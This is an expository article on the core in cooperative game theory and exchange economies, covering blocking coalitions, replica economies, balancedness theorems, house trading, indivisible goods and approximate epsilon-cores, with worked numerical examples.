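# Core stability in exchange economies and data exchange

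## Exchange, coalitions and the core

In economics and game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no group of participants could improve on by trading only among themselves. Outcomes in the core are called core-stable. The idea comes from the study of barter, where anyone may reject a proposed bargain and make another with one or more partners. Most of the theory was developed for ordinary goods, where every unit one person receives is a unit somebody else gave up. More recently, researchers have applied the same test to organisations that exchange datasets, which the giver can copy and keep.

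### Agents, allocations and blocking

An exchange economy consists of a finite number of agents and some goods. Each agent i starts with an endowment ω_i, which lists how much of each good it owns. It also has a utility function u_i, which assigns a number to every bundle of goods, with higher numbers for bundles the agent prefers. An allocation x gives each agent i a bundle x_i. It is feasible if Σ x_i = Σ ω_i, meaning that the agents together receive exactly as much of each good as they started with.

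A coalition is any non-empty set of agents, including a single agent or all of them. With n agents there are 2^n − 1 coalitions, or 15 for four agents and more than a million for twenty. A deviation is a coalition S together with an exchange among its members alone, which gives them bundles y_i that add up to their total endowment. S blocks the allocation x if it has a deviation in which u_i(y_i) > u_i(x_i) for every member i. The core is the set of feasible allocations that no coalition blocks.

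This definition takes a rather simple view of what it means to leave. The standard set-up assumes that agents outside S cannot stop S from getting what its own resources allow (Serrano 2007, *Cooperative Games*). The deviation also does not have to last. In HET Website's *Indeterminacy of Contract*, Gonçalo Fonseca imagines Robinson proposing a trade to Friday and Quixote, who find that they would both do better without him. That is enough to block the proposal, even though Robinson could then break up the new partnership by making Quixote a still better offer. An allocation in the core is therefore very secure, while an allocation outside it might survive in practice because the coalition that could block it would not hold together. Other concepts, such as the bargaining set, count a threat only if it meets further conditions.

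Some economists prefer "improve upon" to "block" because, they argue, a coalition acts to benefit its own members without doing anything to its opponents. Fonseca keeps "block" in the HET Website essay because "improve upon" suggests that the coalition actually leaves to trade on its own, whereas the deviation serves mostly as a threat in bargaining.

### Two traders, then four

Trader A owns 10 units of one good and trader B owns 10 units of a second good. Each has utility √(xy), where x and y are the amounts it holds of the first and second goods. Without trade, each gets √(10 × 0) = 0, so both can gain by trading.

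Suppose two members of a group hold (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂). Their total utility, √(x₁y₁) + √(x₂y₂), is never more than √((x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂)), because the square of the second expression exceeds the square of the first by (√(x₁y₂) − √(x₂y₁))², which cannot be negative. The two are equal when both members hold the goods in the same proportion. So the most total utility a group can reach with X units of the first good and Y of the second is √(XY). The group can divide that total however it likes by choosing what fraction of the whole bundle each member gets.

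A and B together own (10, 10), so their utilities can add up to at most √100 = 10. In an efficient trade, A ends up with t units of each good and B with 10 − t of each, and their utilities are t and 10 − t. Neither can block alone, because each would get 0. The pair cannot block either, because their utilities already add up to 10 and no other trade makes both better off. Every t from 0 to 10 is therefore in the core.

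Now add a copy of each trader, so that there are two As and two Bs. Suppose for the moment that each A gets t and each B gets 10 − t.

| Coalition | Goods it owns | Best utility total | Total under the allocation | Blocks when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only As, or only Bs | one good only | 0 | 0 or more | never |
| One A, one B | (10, 10) | 10 | 10 | never |
| Two As, one B | (20, 10) | √200 ≈ 14.14 | 2t + (10 − t) = 10 + t | t < 4.14 |
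| One A, two Bs | (10, 20) | √200 ≈ 14.14 | t + 2(10 − t) = 20 − t | t > 5.86 |
| Everybody | (20, 20) | 20 | 20 | never |

When t = 3, the two As and one of the Bs have a total utility of 3 + 3 + 7 = 13, but they could reach 14.14 by trading only among themselves. Splitting the extra 1.14 equally raises each A to about 3.38 and the B to about 7.38. Each A receives roughly (4.78, 2.39) and the B receives (10.44, 5.22), which uses up the 20 and 10 units that the three of them own. The other B is left with 10 units of a good that gives it no utility on its own. When there was only one B, an A with a utility of 3 had no better alternative.

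An allocation that treats the two As differently, or the two Bs, is never in the core. The four utilities add up to at most 20, so if either pair fares unequally, the worse-off A and the worse-off B have less than 10 between them, and those two can reach 10 by themselves. Border (2006), in *Core of a replica economy*, proves the general result the same way, using a coalition of the worst-off trader of each type, for preferences that are continuous, strictly monotonic and strictly convex. The core of the four-trader economy is therefore the range of t from 4.14 to 5.86. Adding more copies of the traders narrows the core towards t = 5, the outcome that competitive prices would produce.

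### Where the idea came from

The Oxford economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth worked out essentially this argument in *Mathematical Psychics* in 1881. His traders were Robinson Crusoe, who offered wages, and Friday, who offered labour. William Stanley Jevons had held that barter between two people settles on a single rate of exchange. Edgeworth replied that it could settle on any of a range of bargains, namely those that neither party would refuse outright and that the two could not agree to change. He drew this range as a line and called it the contract curve. Economists now often use that name for all the efficient allocations, and call the part that both traders would accept the core. Edgeworth then added a second, identical trader on each side and showed that this eliminates the ends of the range, because one trader can abandon its twin and deal with both traders on the other side.

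Hardly anyone followed this up until the 1950s, when a group of graduate students at Princeton arrived at the same set from game theory, as *Contextualizing “Edgeworth Market Games”* (Gordon, 2000) recounts. Donald Gillies discussed the core in his 1953 doctoral thesis while studying the solution concept that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proposed for games with many players. Lloyd Shapley lectured that autumn on the core as a solution in its own right. Martin Shubik, by his own account the only one of them expected to know economics, noticed that the idea was already in Edgeworth's work and published the connection in 1959.

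Sources still differ on who deserves credit for the core. The American Economic Association's *Lloyd Shapley, Distinguished Fellow 2007* credits both Shapley and Gillies, while Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, holds that Shapley was the first to define the core as a solution, in 1955. Part of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as inventing the core, since Gillies could have studied the set without proposing it as an answer to how a game should end.

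### Individual rationality and efficiency

Two properties follow almost directly from the definition of the core. A single agent is a coalition whose only deviation is to keep its endowment. No such coalition blocks a core allocation, so u_i(x_i) ≥ u_i(ω_i) for every agent i, which is called individual rationality. The set of all agents is also a coalition, and because it does not block a core allocation, no other feasible allocation makes everyone strictly better off.

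That second property is slightly weaker than Pareto efficiency, the usual standard, which rules out any feasible change that helps someone and hurts no one. It is weaker because blocking requires every member of the coalition to gain. Border distinguishes blocking, where all members gain strictly, from weak blocking, where at least one member gains and none loses.

A small example, with utility functions taken from an example in the lecture notes *The Edgeworth Conjecture*, shows how the two can differ. The first agent has utility x₁, its amount of good 1. The second has utility x₂ + √x₁, where x₂ is its amount of good 2. The first agent starts with 2 units of good 1 and 1 unit of good 2, and the second starts with 1 unit of good 2. Without trade their utilities are 2 and 1. The first agent already owns all of good 1, so no trade can make it strictly better off, and the no-trade allocation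 is in the core by the strict definition. But this allocation is inefficient, because the first agent could give away its unit of good 2 and raise the second agent's utility from 1 to 2 without lowering its own. By the weak definition, the pair therefore blocks it.

Whether this matters depends on the preferences. If they are continuous and strictly monotonic, meaning that more of any good always makes an agent better off, then a coalition can block exactly when it can weakly block, as Border states in a lemma. By continuity, the member who gains can give up a small amount of some good and still be better off, and sharing that amount among the others makes them all strictly better off too. Under such preferences every core allocation is Pareto efficient in the full sense. In the example with traders A and B the choice makes no difference either, because a coalition that can raise its total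 at all can spread the increase over everyone. The choice matters when an agent can give something away without losing anything, as with data. The two definitions then differ on whether an agent with nothing to gain would join a blocking coalition, and the strict definition assumes that it would not.

With two agents, the only coalitions are the individuals and the pair, so the core is the set of allocations that are individually rational and Pareto efficient. With three agents, pairs also constrain the core, sometimes considerably. *The Edgeworth Conjecture* contains an example in which all three agents have utility x₁^(1/4) · x₂^(3/4) and own (2, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 3). Together they own (4, 4), so their utilities can total at most 4. The second agent gets 1 without trading, so it must receive at least 1. The first and third agents together own (3, 3), which gives them a total of 3 without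 the second agent, so they must receive at least 3 between them. The second agent's utility in the core is therefore exactly 1, and it gains nothing from trade. The other pairs limit the first agent's utility to between 0.316 and 0.636, and the third gets the remainder. Individual rationality and efficiency alone would have allowed the second agent a utility of up to about 1.72.

### Fairness

A core allocation need not be fair. In the two-trader economy, t = 0 is in the core, and there A hands over all 10 of its units and receives nothing. B cannot take the units by force, but they are worth nothing to A alone, so A cannot do better by refusing. The core excludes an allocation only if some agent or coalition could do better on its own. An agent's endowment determines what it can threaten to do, so inequality in endowments carries over into the outcome.

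Identical agents can receive different utilities in the core. The argument that ruled this out in the four-trader economy needed equal numbers of As and Bs. Suppose there are two As and only one B. Their total utility is 14.14, and either A can reach a total of 10 with the B. Give one A a utility of 4, the other 1, and the B 9.14. The B and the worse-off A have 10.14 between them, more than the 10 they could reach by trading only with each other, so this division is in the core.

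Serrano presents the core as a prediction of what free bargaining leads to, and uses the Shapley value as his example of a recommendation. The Shapley value gives each agent the average of what it adds when the agents join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. For one A and one B, each adds 0 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so each gets 5. The core contains every division of the 10, including this one.

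### The core and Nash equilibrium

Nash equilibrium is a better-known notion of stability than the core. It is a list of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can do better by changing only its own. Under this notion, agreements hold only if each party would keep to them anyway. The core allows any number of agents to deviate together and assumes that they can commit to what they agree.

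A Nash equilibrium need not be in the core, and a core allocation need not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose A and B simultaneously decide how many units of their own good to hand to the other. Handing over nothing is a Nash equilibrium, since both have utility 0 and neither can raise it by giving goods away alone. It is not in the core, because the pair can block it, for example by swapping 5 units each. That swap is in the core and gives each a utility of 5, but it is not a Nash equilibrium. If A expects B to hand over 5 units regardless, A does better to keep all 10 of its own, for a utility of √(10 × 5) ≈ 7.07. This deviation does not block the swap, because a coalition can block only with its own endowment and A would need B's 5 units.

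The core therefore assumes contracts or some other way to make exchanges simultaneous. But it does not depend on the details of the bargaining, such as who speaks first, whereas non-cooperative predictions are often very sensitive to them. The two approaches sometimes give the same result. Serrano describes a negotiation procedure by Motty Perry and Philip Reny in which any player may propose a coalition and a division of its gains at any moment. Under certain conditions, one class of equilibria of that procedure yields exactly the core.

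### Transferable and non-transferable utility

If the agents can also make payments, and each values an extra unit of money equally however much it already has, then what a coalition S can achieve is described by a single number v(S), the most it can earn in total. This is the case of transferable utility. A division (x₁, …, x_n) of v(N), where N is the set of all agents, is in the core if Σ_{i∈S} x_i ≥ v(S) for every coalition S. If some coalition received less, its members could leave, earn v(S) on their own, and divide it so that each gets more than before.

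Without such payments, utility is non-transferable. Each member's utility depends on the bundle it receives, and a coalition S is described by the set V(S) of utility combinations its members can achieve. Suppose that B cared only about the amount of the first good, while A kept its utility of √(xy). A would then keep all of the second good, and if B got z units of the first, their utilities would be √(10(10 − z)) and z. Raising B's utility from 0 to 1 would lower A's by about 0.51, while raising it from 9 to 10 would lower A's by about 3.16, so no single total describes the utilities this pair can achieve.

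The original example is a hybrid. It had no money, but a coalition could divide its total utility as freely as if it had, because every trader had the same utility function and doubling a bundle doubled its utility. The core does not depend on totals like the 14.14, though. If every trader's utility had been xy instead of √(xy), each would have ranked all bundles the same way and the core would have been the same, but the sum of the utilities would no longer have been useful. Data exchange without payments is a problem with non-transferable utility, where only each agent's own ranking matters.

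Calculations are easier in the transferable case. *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition* (Shapley and Shubik, 1963) describes a family of games in which three players earn 3 together, each earns 0 alone, and any two earn some amount p. A division of the 3 is in the core if every pair receives at least p and nobody receives less than 0. Adding up the three pair conditions counts each player twice, so the core can exist only if 2 × 3 is at least 3p, which means p is at most 2. When p is 0, every division that gives nobody less than 0 is in the core, and when p is 1, a large set still is. When p is 2, only the equal division (1, 1, 1) remains. When p is 3, as in a vote where any majority takes everything, the core is empty because some pair can improve on any division. If two players settle on 1.5 each, the third can offer one of them 1.6 and keep 1.4, and the player now left out can break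 up that arrangement in the same way.

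## When a core-stable allocation exists

The core can be empty. For example, suppose three players divide a prize of 1 by majority vote, so any two of them can take all of it. A core allocation must give every pair a total of at least 1. Adding up the three pairs' totals counts each player twice, so the three players would need at least 3/2, but they have only 1.

### Balanced collections

The figure of 3/2 is also what the players would earn in total if each split its time equally between the two pairs it belongs to. Each of the three pairs would operate half the time and earn 1/2. The core is empty because the players would earn more this way than by all working together.

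The general condition uses the same idea. A collection of coalitions is balanced if each coalition S in it can be given a non-negative weight w_S so that, for every agent, the weights of the coalitions containing that agent add up to 1. The three pairs are balanced with weights of 1/2, and any division of the agents into separate groups is balanced with weights of 1. With four agents, the coalitions {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4} are balanced with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. If the weights are read as shares of time, agent 1 spends a third of its time with each of the others, who spend their remaining two thirds together as a trio.

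A game with transferable utility is balanced if Σ w_S v(S) ≤ v(N) for every balanced collection and its weights. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem is that such a game has a non-empty core if and only if it is balanced. Olga Bondareva published it in the early 1960s, and Lloyd Shapley published it independently in 1967.

One direction uses the same addition as the majority vote, with weights. If x is in the core, then every coalition S receives at least v(S), so Σ w_S v(S) ≤ Σ w_S Σ_{i∈S} x_i. The weights on each x_i add up to 1, so the right-hand side is Σ x_i = v(N). For the other direction, finding the smallest total payment that satisfies every coalition is a linear programme, and its dual is to find the most that the players could earn by splitting their time. By the duality theorem, the two amounts are equal. So if splitting time cannot earn more than v(N), a total of v(N) is enough to satisfy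 every coalition.

It is enough to check the minimal balanced collections, which contain no smaller balanced collection. Shapley (1972) notes in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* that these have unique weights and at most n members. If three players never lose by merging coalitions, the only condition to check is v({1,2}) + v({1,3}) + v({2,3}) ≤ 2v(N). Games with four players have more conditions. Suppose player 1 can win a prize of 1 with any single partner, and the other three can win it together without player 1. Giving weight 1/3 to each pair that includes player 1 and 2/3 to the coalition of the other three yields a total of 5/3, which exceeds the prize, so this core is also empty.

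### Why exchange economies are balanced

Without transferable utility there are no totals to compare, so the condition has to be about lists of utilities, with one level u_i for each agent i. A game is balanced if, whenever every coalition in a balanced collection can on its own give each member i at least u_i, all the agents together can also give every agent i at least u_i. Herbert Scarf proved in *The Core of an N Person Game* (1967) that every balanced game has a non-empty core. His proof follows a path of steps towards a core outcome. Shapley later gave a shorter proof based on a generalisation of Sperner's lemma, a result about labelling the corners of a triangulated figure. Unlike the Bondareva–Shapley condition, Scarf's is sufficient but not necessary.

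An exchange economy with divisible goods and concave utilities satisfies Scarf's condition, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let each coalition S in a balanced collection have an exchange that gives its member i a bundle y_i^S with utility at least u_i. Now give every agent the weighted average of the bundles it would have received in its various coalitions:

z_i = Σ_{S∋i} w_S y_i^S.

These averages are feasible. Each coalition S hands out exactly what its members own, so the total handed out is Σ_S w_S Σ_{i∈S} ω_i. The weights on each endowment ω_i add up to 1, so this total equals Σ ω_i. Because utility is concave, an average of bundles that are each worth at least u_i to agent i is also worth at least u_i to that agent. All the agents together can therefore achieve every u_i at once, and by Scarf's theorem the core is non-empty.

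The goods must be divisible because z_i might contain half a unit of a good. Concavity ensures that the mixture is at least as good as the worst bundle in it. Without concavity, the mixture could be worse than every bundle in it, as it would be for someone who wanted a full course of one medicine or of another but had no use for half of each. Quasi-concavity is enough, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. Shapley's version of the argument also lets agents produce goods.

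If the agents can also pay each other in money, the result has a converse. Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, considered economies with money in which every utility function is continuous and concave. Any subset of the agents forms an economy of the same kind, so the game played by any subset, including the full set, has a nonempty core. They called games with this property totally balanced, and proved that every totally balanced game comes from some market. To construct the market, they treated each player's participation as a divisible good of which that player owns one unit. A bundle of participation is worth the most it could earn when divided among the possible coalitions.

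Therefore, no market of this kind can generate the majority vote. Shapley and Shubik also give a four-player game that has a core but cannot come from a market. All four players together earn 2, any three earn 1, and any two of players 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, while a single player, or player 4 with one partner, earns nothing. The allocation that pays each player 1/2 is in the core. But players 1, 2 and 3 on their own face the same game as the majority vote, which has no core.

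### Competitive prices

A competitive equilibrium is an allocation x and a price vector p such that each agent's bundle x_i is the best it can afford by selling its endowment ω_i, and the bundles add up to the total endowment. Every such allocation is in the core. Suppose a coalition S could block x by giving each member i a bundle y_i that it prefers to x_i. Since x_i was the best bundle i could afford, y_i must cost more than i's endowment, so p · y_i > p · ω_i. Summing over S gives p · Σ y_i > p · Σ ω_i. But the coalition can only redistribute its own goods, so Σ y_i = Σ ω_i, which contradicts the inequality.

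This argument does not use concavity or divisibility. Without them, an equilibrium may not exist, but when suitable prices do exist, the argument gives a second way to show that the core is non-empty.

In the economy of traders A and B, the equilibrium prices are equal, and each trader swaps 5 units for 5. Both get a utility of 5, the midpoint of the core. Identical agents also get equal utility at competitive prices. With two As and one B, the core contains a division that gives one A a utility of 4 and the other 1, but at competitive prices both As have the same income and tastes, so each gets 3.54.

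The core usually contains other allocations too. How many others depends on how much competition there is, and the trading example makes it possible to calculate this exactly. Take r copies of each trader, and again let each A get t and each B get 10 − t. A coalition of a As and b Bs owns (10a, 10b), so it can reach a total of 10√(ab). It blocks when at + b(10 − t) < 10√(ab), and if a is larger than b, this simplifies to

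t < 10 / (1 + √(a/b)).

The bound is highest when a/b is as close to 1 as possible, which happens in the coalition of all r As and r − 1 of the Bs. The lower end of the core is therefore 10/(1 + √(r/(r−1))), and by symmetry the upper end is 10 minus that.

| Copies of each trader | Range of t in the core |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 10 |
| 2 | 4.14 to 5.86 |
| 3 | 4.49 to 5.51 |
| 10 | 4.87 to 5.13 |
| 100 | 4.99 to 5.01 |

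Most of the effect comes from the first extra pair of traders. After that, the distance from 5 is about 1.25/r, so it roughly halves each time the number of traders doubles. *The Edgeworth Conjecture* contains a similar calculation for traders who start with (2, 1) and (1, 2). Their lowest core utility rises from 1.414 to 1.472 and then 1.483, approaching the competitive value of 1.5. The core is narrow from the start because these traders have less to gain from each other.

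Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963 that if preferences are continuous, strictly convex and monotonic, the only allocations that remain in the core however many times the economy is copied are the competitive equilibria. In 1964 Robert Aumann proved that in an economy with a continuum of traders, each too small to matter individually, the core and the set of competitive equilibria coincide.

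Border's proof shows where the prices come from. Suppose an allocation is in the core of every replica, and consider all the net trades that would make each type of agent better off. If some weighted mixture of these trades cancelled out, small adjustments would turn the weights into fractions k_i/n with a common denominator. A coalition with k_i members of each type i could then carry out the trades by itself, so it would block the allocation in the economy with n copies. Therefore no mixture cancels out, and the separating hyperplane theorem gives prices at which no improving trade has a negative cost. At these prices, no agent can find a better bundle that costs less than its endowment, which is very nearly the definition of an equilibrium.

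### Trading houses

The averaging argument fails when goods come in whole units. In 1974 Shapley and Scarf studied perhaps the simplest economy of that kind, in which there is no money and each agent owns one house, wants exactly one, and ranks all of them. By rounding the averaged allocation to whole houses, they showed that the core is never empty. David Gale then pointed out a much easier method, now known as top trading cycles.

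Every agent points to the owner of its favourite house, possibly itself. Since there are finitely many agents, the pointers must form a cycle. Each agent in the cycle takes the house it pointed to and leaves. The remaining agents then point to their favourites among the houses that are left, and so on until nobody remains. In the following example, agent i owns house i.

| Agent | Ranking of houses, best first | Leaves in round | Receives |
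|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the first round, agents 1 and 2 point to each other, while 3 points to 1 and 4 points to 2. Agents 1 and 2 swap houses and leave. In the second round, only agents 3 and 4 remain. Each prefers the other's house, so they swap too.

No coalition blocks the result. Agents 1 and 2 have their favourite houses, so neither would be in a coalition where every member does strictly better. The remaining agents, 3 and 4, own only houses 3 and 4, and each already has the one it prefers. The same reasoning works for any number of agents. In any coalition, consider a member who left in the earliest round. All the coalition's houses were still available in that round, and this member took its favourite of the available houses, so the coalition cannot give it a better one.

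The outcome is also a competitive equilibrium. If houses 1 and 2 cost 2 each and houses 3 and 4 cost 1 each, every agent gets the best house it can afford. Agent 3 would rather have house 1, but selling house 3 does not raise enough to buy it.

With houses, the difference between blocking and weak blocking matters. The strong core is the set of allocations that no coalition weakly blocks. Roth and Postlewaite (1977), in *Weak Versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, proved that if no agent is indifferent between any two houses, the strong core contains exactly one allocation, the unique competitive allocation.

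The ordinary core can be larger, and it can include allocations that agents would abandon by trading again. In an example that Roth and Postlewaite take from Shapley and Scarf, three agents could each get their favourite house through a three-way trade, but instead agents 1 and 2 swap houses and agent 3 keeps its own. Agents 1 and 3 would both prefer the three-way trade, but they need agent 2's house for it. Agent 2 already has its favourite and would gain nothing, so no coalition blocks the swap. After the swap, however, agent 1 owns the house that agent 3 wants and agent 3 owns the house that agent 1 wants, so they trade.

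The strong core can be empty when agents can be indifferent between houses. Suppose that agents 1 and 3 both want house 2 most and rank their own houses second, and that agent 2 likes houses 1 and 3 equally and better than its own. Whichever of agents 1 and 3 gets house 2, the other can form a weak block by offering agent 2 an equally good swap. Shared ownership can have a similar effect. *The core in the housing market model with fractional endowments* (2025) has a four-agent example in which two agents own identical shares of houses and both want to exchange them with a third, for whom either exchange is ideal. To prevent weak blocks, the third agent would have to trade its whole endowment with each of the two, which is impossible.

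### Several indivisible items

The good news about houses does not extend to agents who want more than one item. Echenique, Goel and Lee (2022), in *Stable allocations in discrete economies*, give an example with three agents who each own a left and a right shoe and need one of each. Agent i owns ℓ_i and r_i, and the only pairs that each agent likes at least as much as its own are, in order of preference:

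| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Own pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ℓ₁, r₂ | ℓ₃, r₁ | ℓ₁, r₁ |
| 2 | ℓ₂, r₃ | ℓ₂, r₁ | ℓ₂, r₂ |
| 3 | ℓ₁, r₃ | ℓ₃, r₂ | ℓ₃, r₃ |

The only trades that leave nobody worse off are swaps between two agents. If agents 1 and 2 swap right shoes, agent 1 gets its first choice and agent 2 its second. But agents 2 and 3 can then do better by swapping right shoes. Agents 1 and 3 can block that trade by swapping left shoes, and agents 1 and 2 can block the left-shoe swap with the original one, so the core is empty.

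Scarf's condition fails here. Every pair of agents can give both of its members at least their second choice, and the three pairs are balanced with weights of 1/2. But the three agents together cannot give everyone at least their second choice. Averaging the pairs' allocations would give agent 1 half of each of ℓ₁, r₂, ℓ₃ and r₁, and half-items cannot be worn.

The core can be empty even when each agent adds up the values of its two shoes, unlike agent 1, which likes r₂ only with ℓ₁ and ℓ₃ only with r₁. Echenique and colleagues show this with a four-agent example due to Konishi, Quint and Wako. Apart from not trading, the example has only three allocations that leave every agent at least as well off as with its own pair.

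| Trade | Utilities of agents 1, 2, 3, 4 | Blocked by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 6, 6, 6 | any of the trades below |
| 1, 2 and 4 trade among themselves | 5, 8, 6, 7 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 and 4 swap both shoes | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 and 3 swap right shoes | 4, 7, 8, 6 | 1, 2 and 4 |

So some further restriction on preferences is necessary. Echenique and colleagues proved that the core is non-empty if each agent sorts the items into acceptable and unacceptable ones and cares only about how many acceptable items it gets. Their proof repairs the averaging argument. Averaging the coalitions' allocations gives each agent fractions of acceptable items that add up to at least its target, which is a whole number. Because each agent values all its acceptable items equally, one can shift the fractions between items and between agents until everyone has enough whole items. This is impossible in the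 four-agent example, because an agent that trades part of one shoe for part of another may end up worse off.

They proved the same for economies with several categories of goods, such as houses, cars and boats, where each item is either acceptable to an agent or not, and an agent's utility is the number of categories in which it has an acceptable item. *Core-Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors* (2026) extends this to "binary assignment valuations", in which an agent has positions to fill, each item either suits a position or does not, and utility is the greatest number of positions the agent can fill with its items. The proof translates the economy into a kidney exchange, in which goods become altruistic donors and positions become patients with incompatible donors.

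A core-stable allocation can also exist without all-or-nothing preferences if merging coalitions never causes conflicts. Echenique and colleagues say an economy has gains from trade if, whenever two coalitions have each arranged an exchange, the combined coalition can give every member at least as much utility as those exchanges did. Someone who belonged to both coalitions need only get the lower of its two utilities. If, in addition, no agent is indifferent between any two bundles, the core is non-empty. The gains-from-trade condition can fail even when agents benefit from trading, as in the three-agent shoe economy. Agent 1 can get ℓ₁ and r₂ by trading with agent 2, and agent 3 can get ℓ₃ and r₂ by trading with agent 2. All three together cannot satisfy both agents 1 and 3, because every pair of shoes that would satisfy agent 3 contains either ℓ₁ or r₂.

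Another option is to keep the preferences and relax the notion of stability. In the bargaining set, a coalition's objection does not count if another coalition has a counter-objection that would undo it. Echenique and colleagues use a version limited to pairs, in which the countering pair must include one member of the objecting pair. They showed that a generalisation of top trading cycles finds an allocation in this set if agents always prefer more items, are never indifferent, and can trade so that raising one partner's utility never lowers the other's by more. In the three-agent shoe economy, where the core is empty, all three swaps are in the pairwise bargaining set, since any pair that breaks up a swap can itself be broken up by another pair.

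## Approximate stability: the epsilon-core and its variants

When the core is empty, some coalition can always gain by leaving, but it may gain very little. An outcome just outside a non-empty core may also last, because a coalition's members have to find each other, agree on terms and perhaps pay a lawyer before they can leave. Kovalenkov and Wooders (1997), in *Approximate cores of games and economies with clubs*, give the cost of forming coalitions as one reason to study approximate cores, in which a coalition can block an outcome only if its gain exceeds some amount ε. Versions of the approximate core differ in how they measure the gain and which coalitions they consider.

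### Total gains and gains per member

*Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences* (Shapley and Shubik, 1966) introduced two versions of the ε-core for games with transferable utility. One of them, the strong ε-core, consists of the divisions x of v(N) in which Σ_{i∈S} x_i ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S smaller than N. No coalition can raise its total by more than ε by leaving. This definition suits cases where leaving has a fixed cost, such as the fee for drawing up one contract.

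The weak ε-core replaces ε with ε|S|, where |S| is the number of members in coalition S. No coalition can then leave and give each of its members more than ε extra. This definition suits cases where each member has its own cost of leaving, such as moving its records to a new system.

In the majority game, where any two of three players can take a prize of 1, the strong epsilon-core requires each pair to receive at least 1 − ε. The three pairs' totals add up to 2, so 2 ≥ 3(1 − ε) and ε must be at least 1/3. The weak epsilon-core requires each pair to receive at least 1 − 2ε, so ε must be at least 1/6. Equal division attains both minimums, because a pair that abandons it gains 1/3 in total, or 1/6 per player.

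The smallest ε for which the weak ε-core is non-empty also determines how much extra money would make the core non-empty. If x is in the weak ε-core, paying every player an extra ε satisfies every coalition. Conversely, if dividing some total larger than v(N) satisfies every coalition, taking the same amount ε from each player until the total is v(N) gives a division in the weak ε-core. So the smallest ε is the smallest extra amount needed divided by the number of players. The three-player majority game needs an extra 1/2, so its smallest ε is 1/6.

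Sources use these names differently. *Market games and clubs* (Wooders, 2008) calls the per-member version the uniform ε-core, and uses "weak ε-core" for a looser condition under which a fraction of the players can also be ignored. The HET Website uses "ε-core" for a limit on the size of coalitions, not on how much they gain.

The strong ε-core shrinks as ε falls, and the least core is the strong ε-core at the smallest ε for which it is nonempty. In the majority game, this smallest ε is 1/3, and the least core contains only the equal division.

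When the core is non-empty, ε can be negative, and the least core then contains the divisions that maximize the smallest margin by which any smaller group gets more than it could on its own. In the economy with two As and one B, the three utilities add up to 14.14, and either A can reach 10 with the B. If one A gets a, its margin is a, because it would get nothing alone. The other A and the B get 14.14 − a, so their margin is 4.14 − a. The smaller of these margins is largest when a = 2.07, so the least core gives each A 2.07 and the B 10, at ε = −2.07. Competitive prices give each A 3.54, which is also in the core, but the margin of an A and the B is then only 0.61.

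The least core can contain more than one division. The nucleolus is a single division that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Maschler, Peleg and Shapley (1977) found in *Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts* that the nucleolus lies in the least core of every game in which merging separate coalitions never lowers their total.

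### Large markets without convex preferences

The majority game can arise from trade if utility is not concave. Suppose three agents each own one unit of a medicine. A full course is two units and is worth 1 in money to whoever takes it, while half a course is worth nothing. Any two agents can earn 1 together, and all three together can also earn 1, so this is the majority game.

If n is even, everyone can pair up and receive 1/2, and no coalition can do better. If n is odd, one unit is always wasted and the core is empty. Any n − 1 agents can earn (n − 1)/2, the same total as all n, so they could leave and keep the remaining agent's share. Some agent has a share of at least (n − 1)/(2n), so the strong ε must be at least that large. Equal division achieves this bound. Under it, a departing coalition gains at most 1/(2n) per member, which is the smallest possible weak ε.

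| Agents | Total earned | Smallest strong ε | Smallest weak ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.455 | 0.045 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.495 | 0.005 |

With 101 agents, a group of 100 can still gain almost half a course by leaving one agent behind, but each member's share of that gain is tiny. If leaving reduces the group's total gain by 0.1, however many leave, no division is stable. If it reduces each member's gain by 0.1, the equal division is stable by a wide margin.

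Shapley and Shubik proved in 1966 that this happens generally in exchange economies with money. Even if preferences are not convex, an economy with enough traders has an outcome that no coalition can profitably upset, provided leaving costs each member some amount. Without convexity, averaging the coalitions' allocations can leave agents with useless mixtures, like half a course of medicine. But a lemma by Shapley and Jon Folkman implies that the number of agents who have to accept such mixtures depends on the number of goods and does not grow with the number of agents. *Quasi-Equilibria in Markets with Non-Convex Preferences* (Starr, 1967) shows similarly that, with enough traders, the departure from competitive equilibrium is small relative to the size of the market.

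Later work estimated how many agents are enough. Suppose there are T types of agent, no coalition earns more than C per member, and coalitions of at most B members can earn everything that larger ones can by splitting up. Kovalenkov and Wooders, in *Advances in the Theory of Large Cooperative Games*, show that the weak ε-core is then non-empty whenever

ε ≥ TC(B − 1)/n.

If these conditions hold only approximately, the bound rises by the size of the errors. In the medicine example, T = 1, C = 1/2 and B = 2, so the bound is 1/(2n), which is the exact answer.

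The condition on B matters. Kovalenkov and Wooders describe a vote among 3m players in which any group of at least 2m can take 2m units, and smaller groups get nothing. The 2m players with the lowest payoffs hold at most two thirds of the total, or 4m/3. For any m, they can therefore gain at least 2m/3 by acting together, which is 1/3 each. Adding voters doesn't shrink the gain per player, because the number needed to win grows at the same rate.

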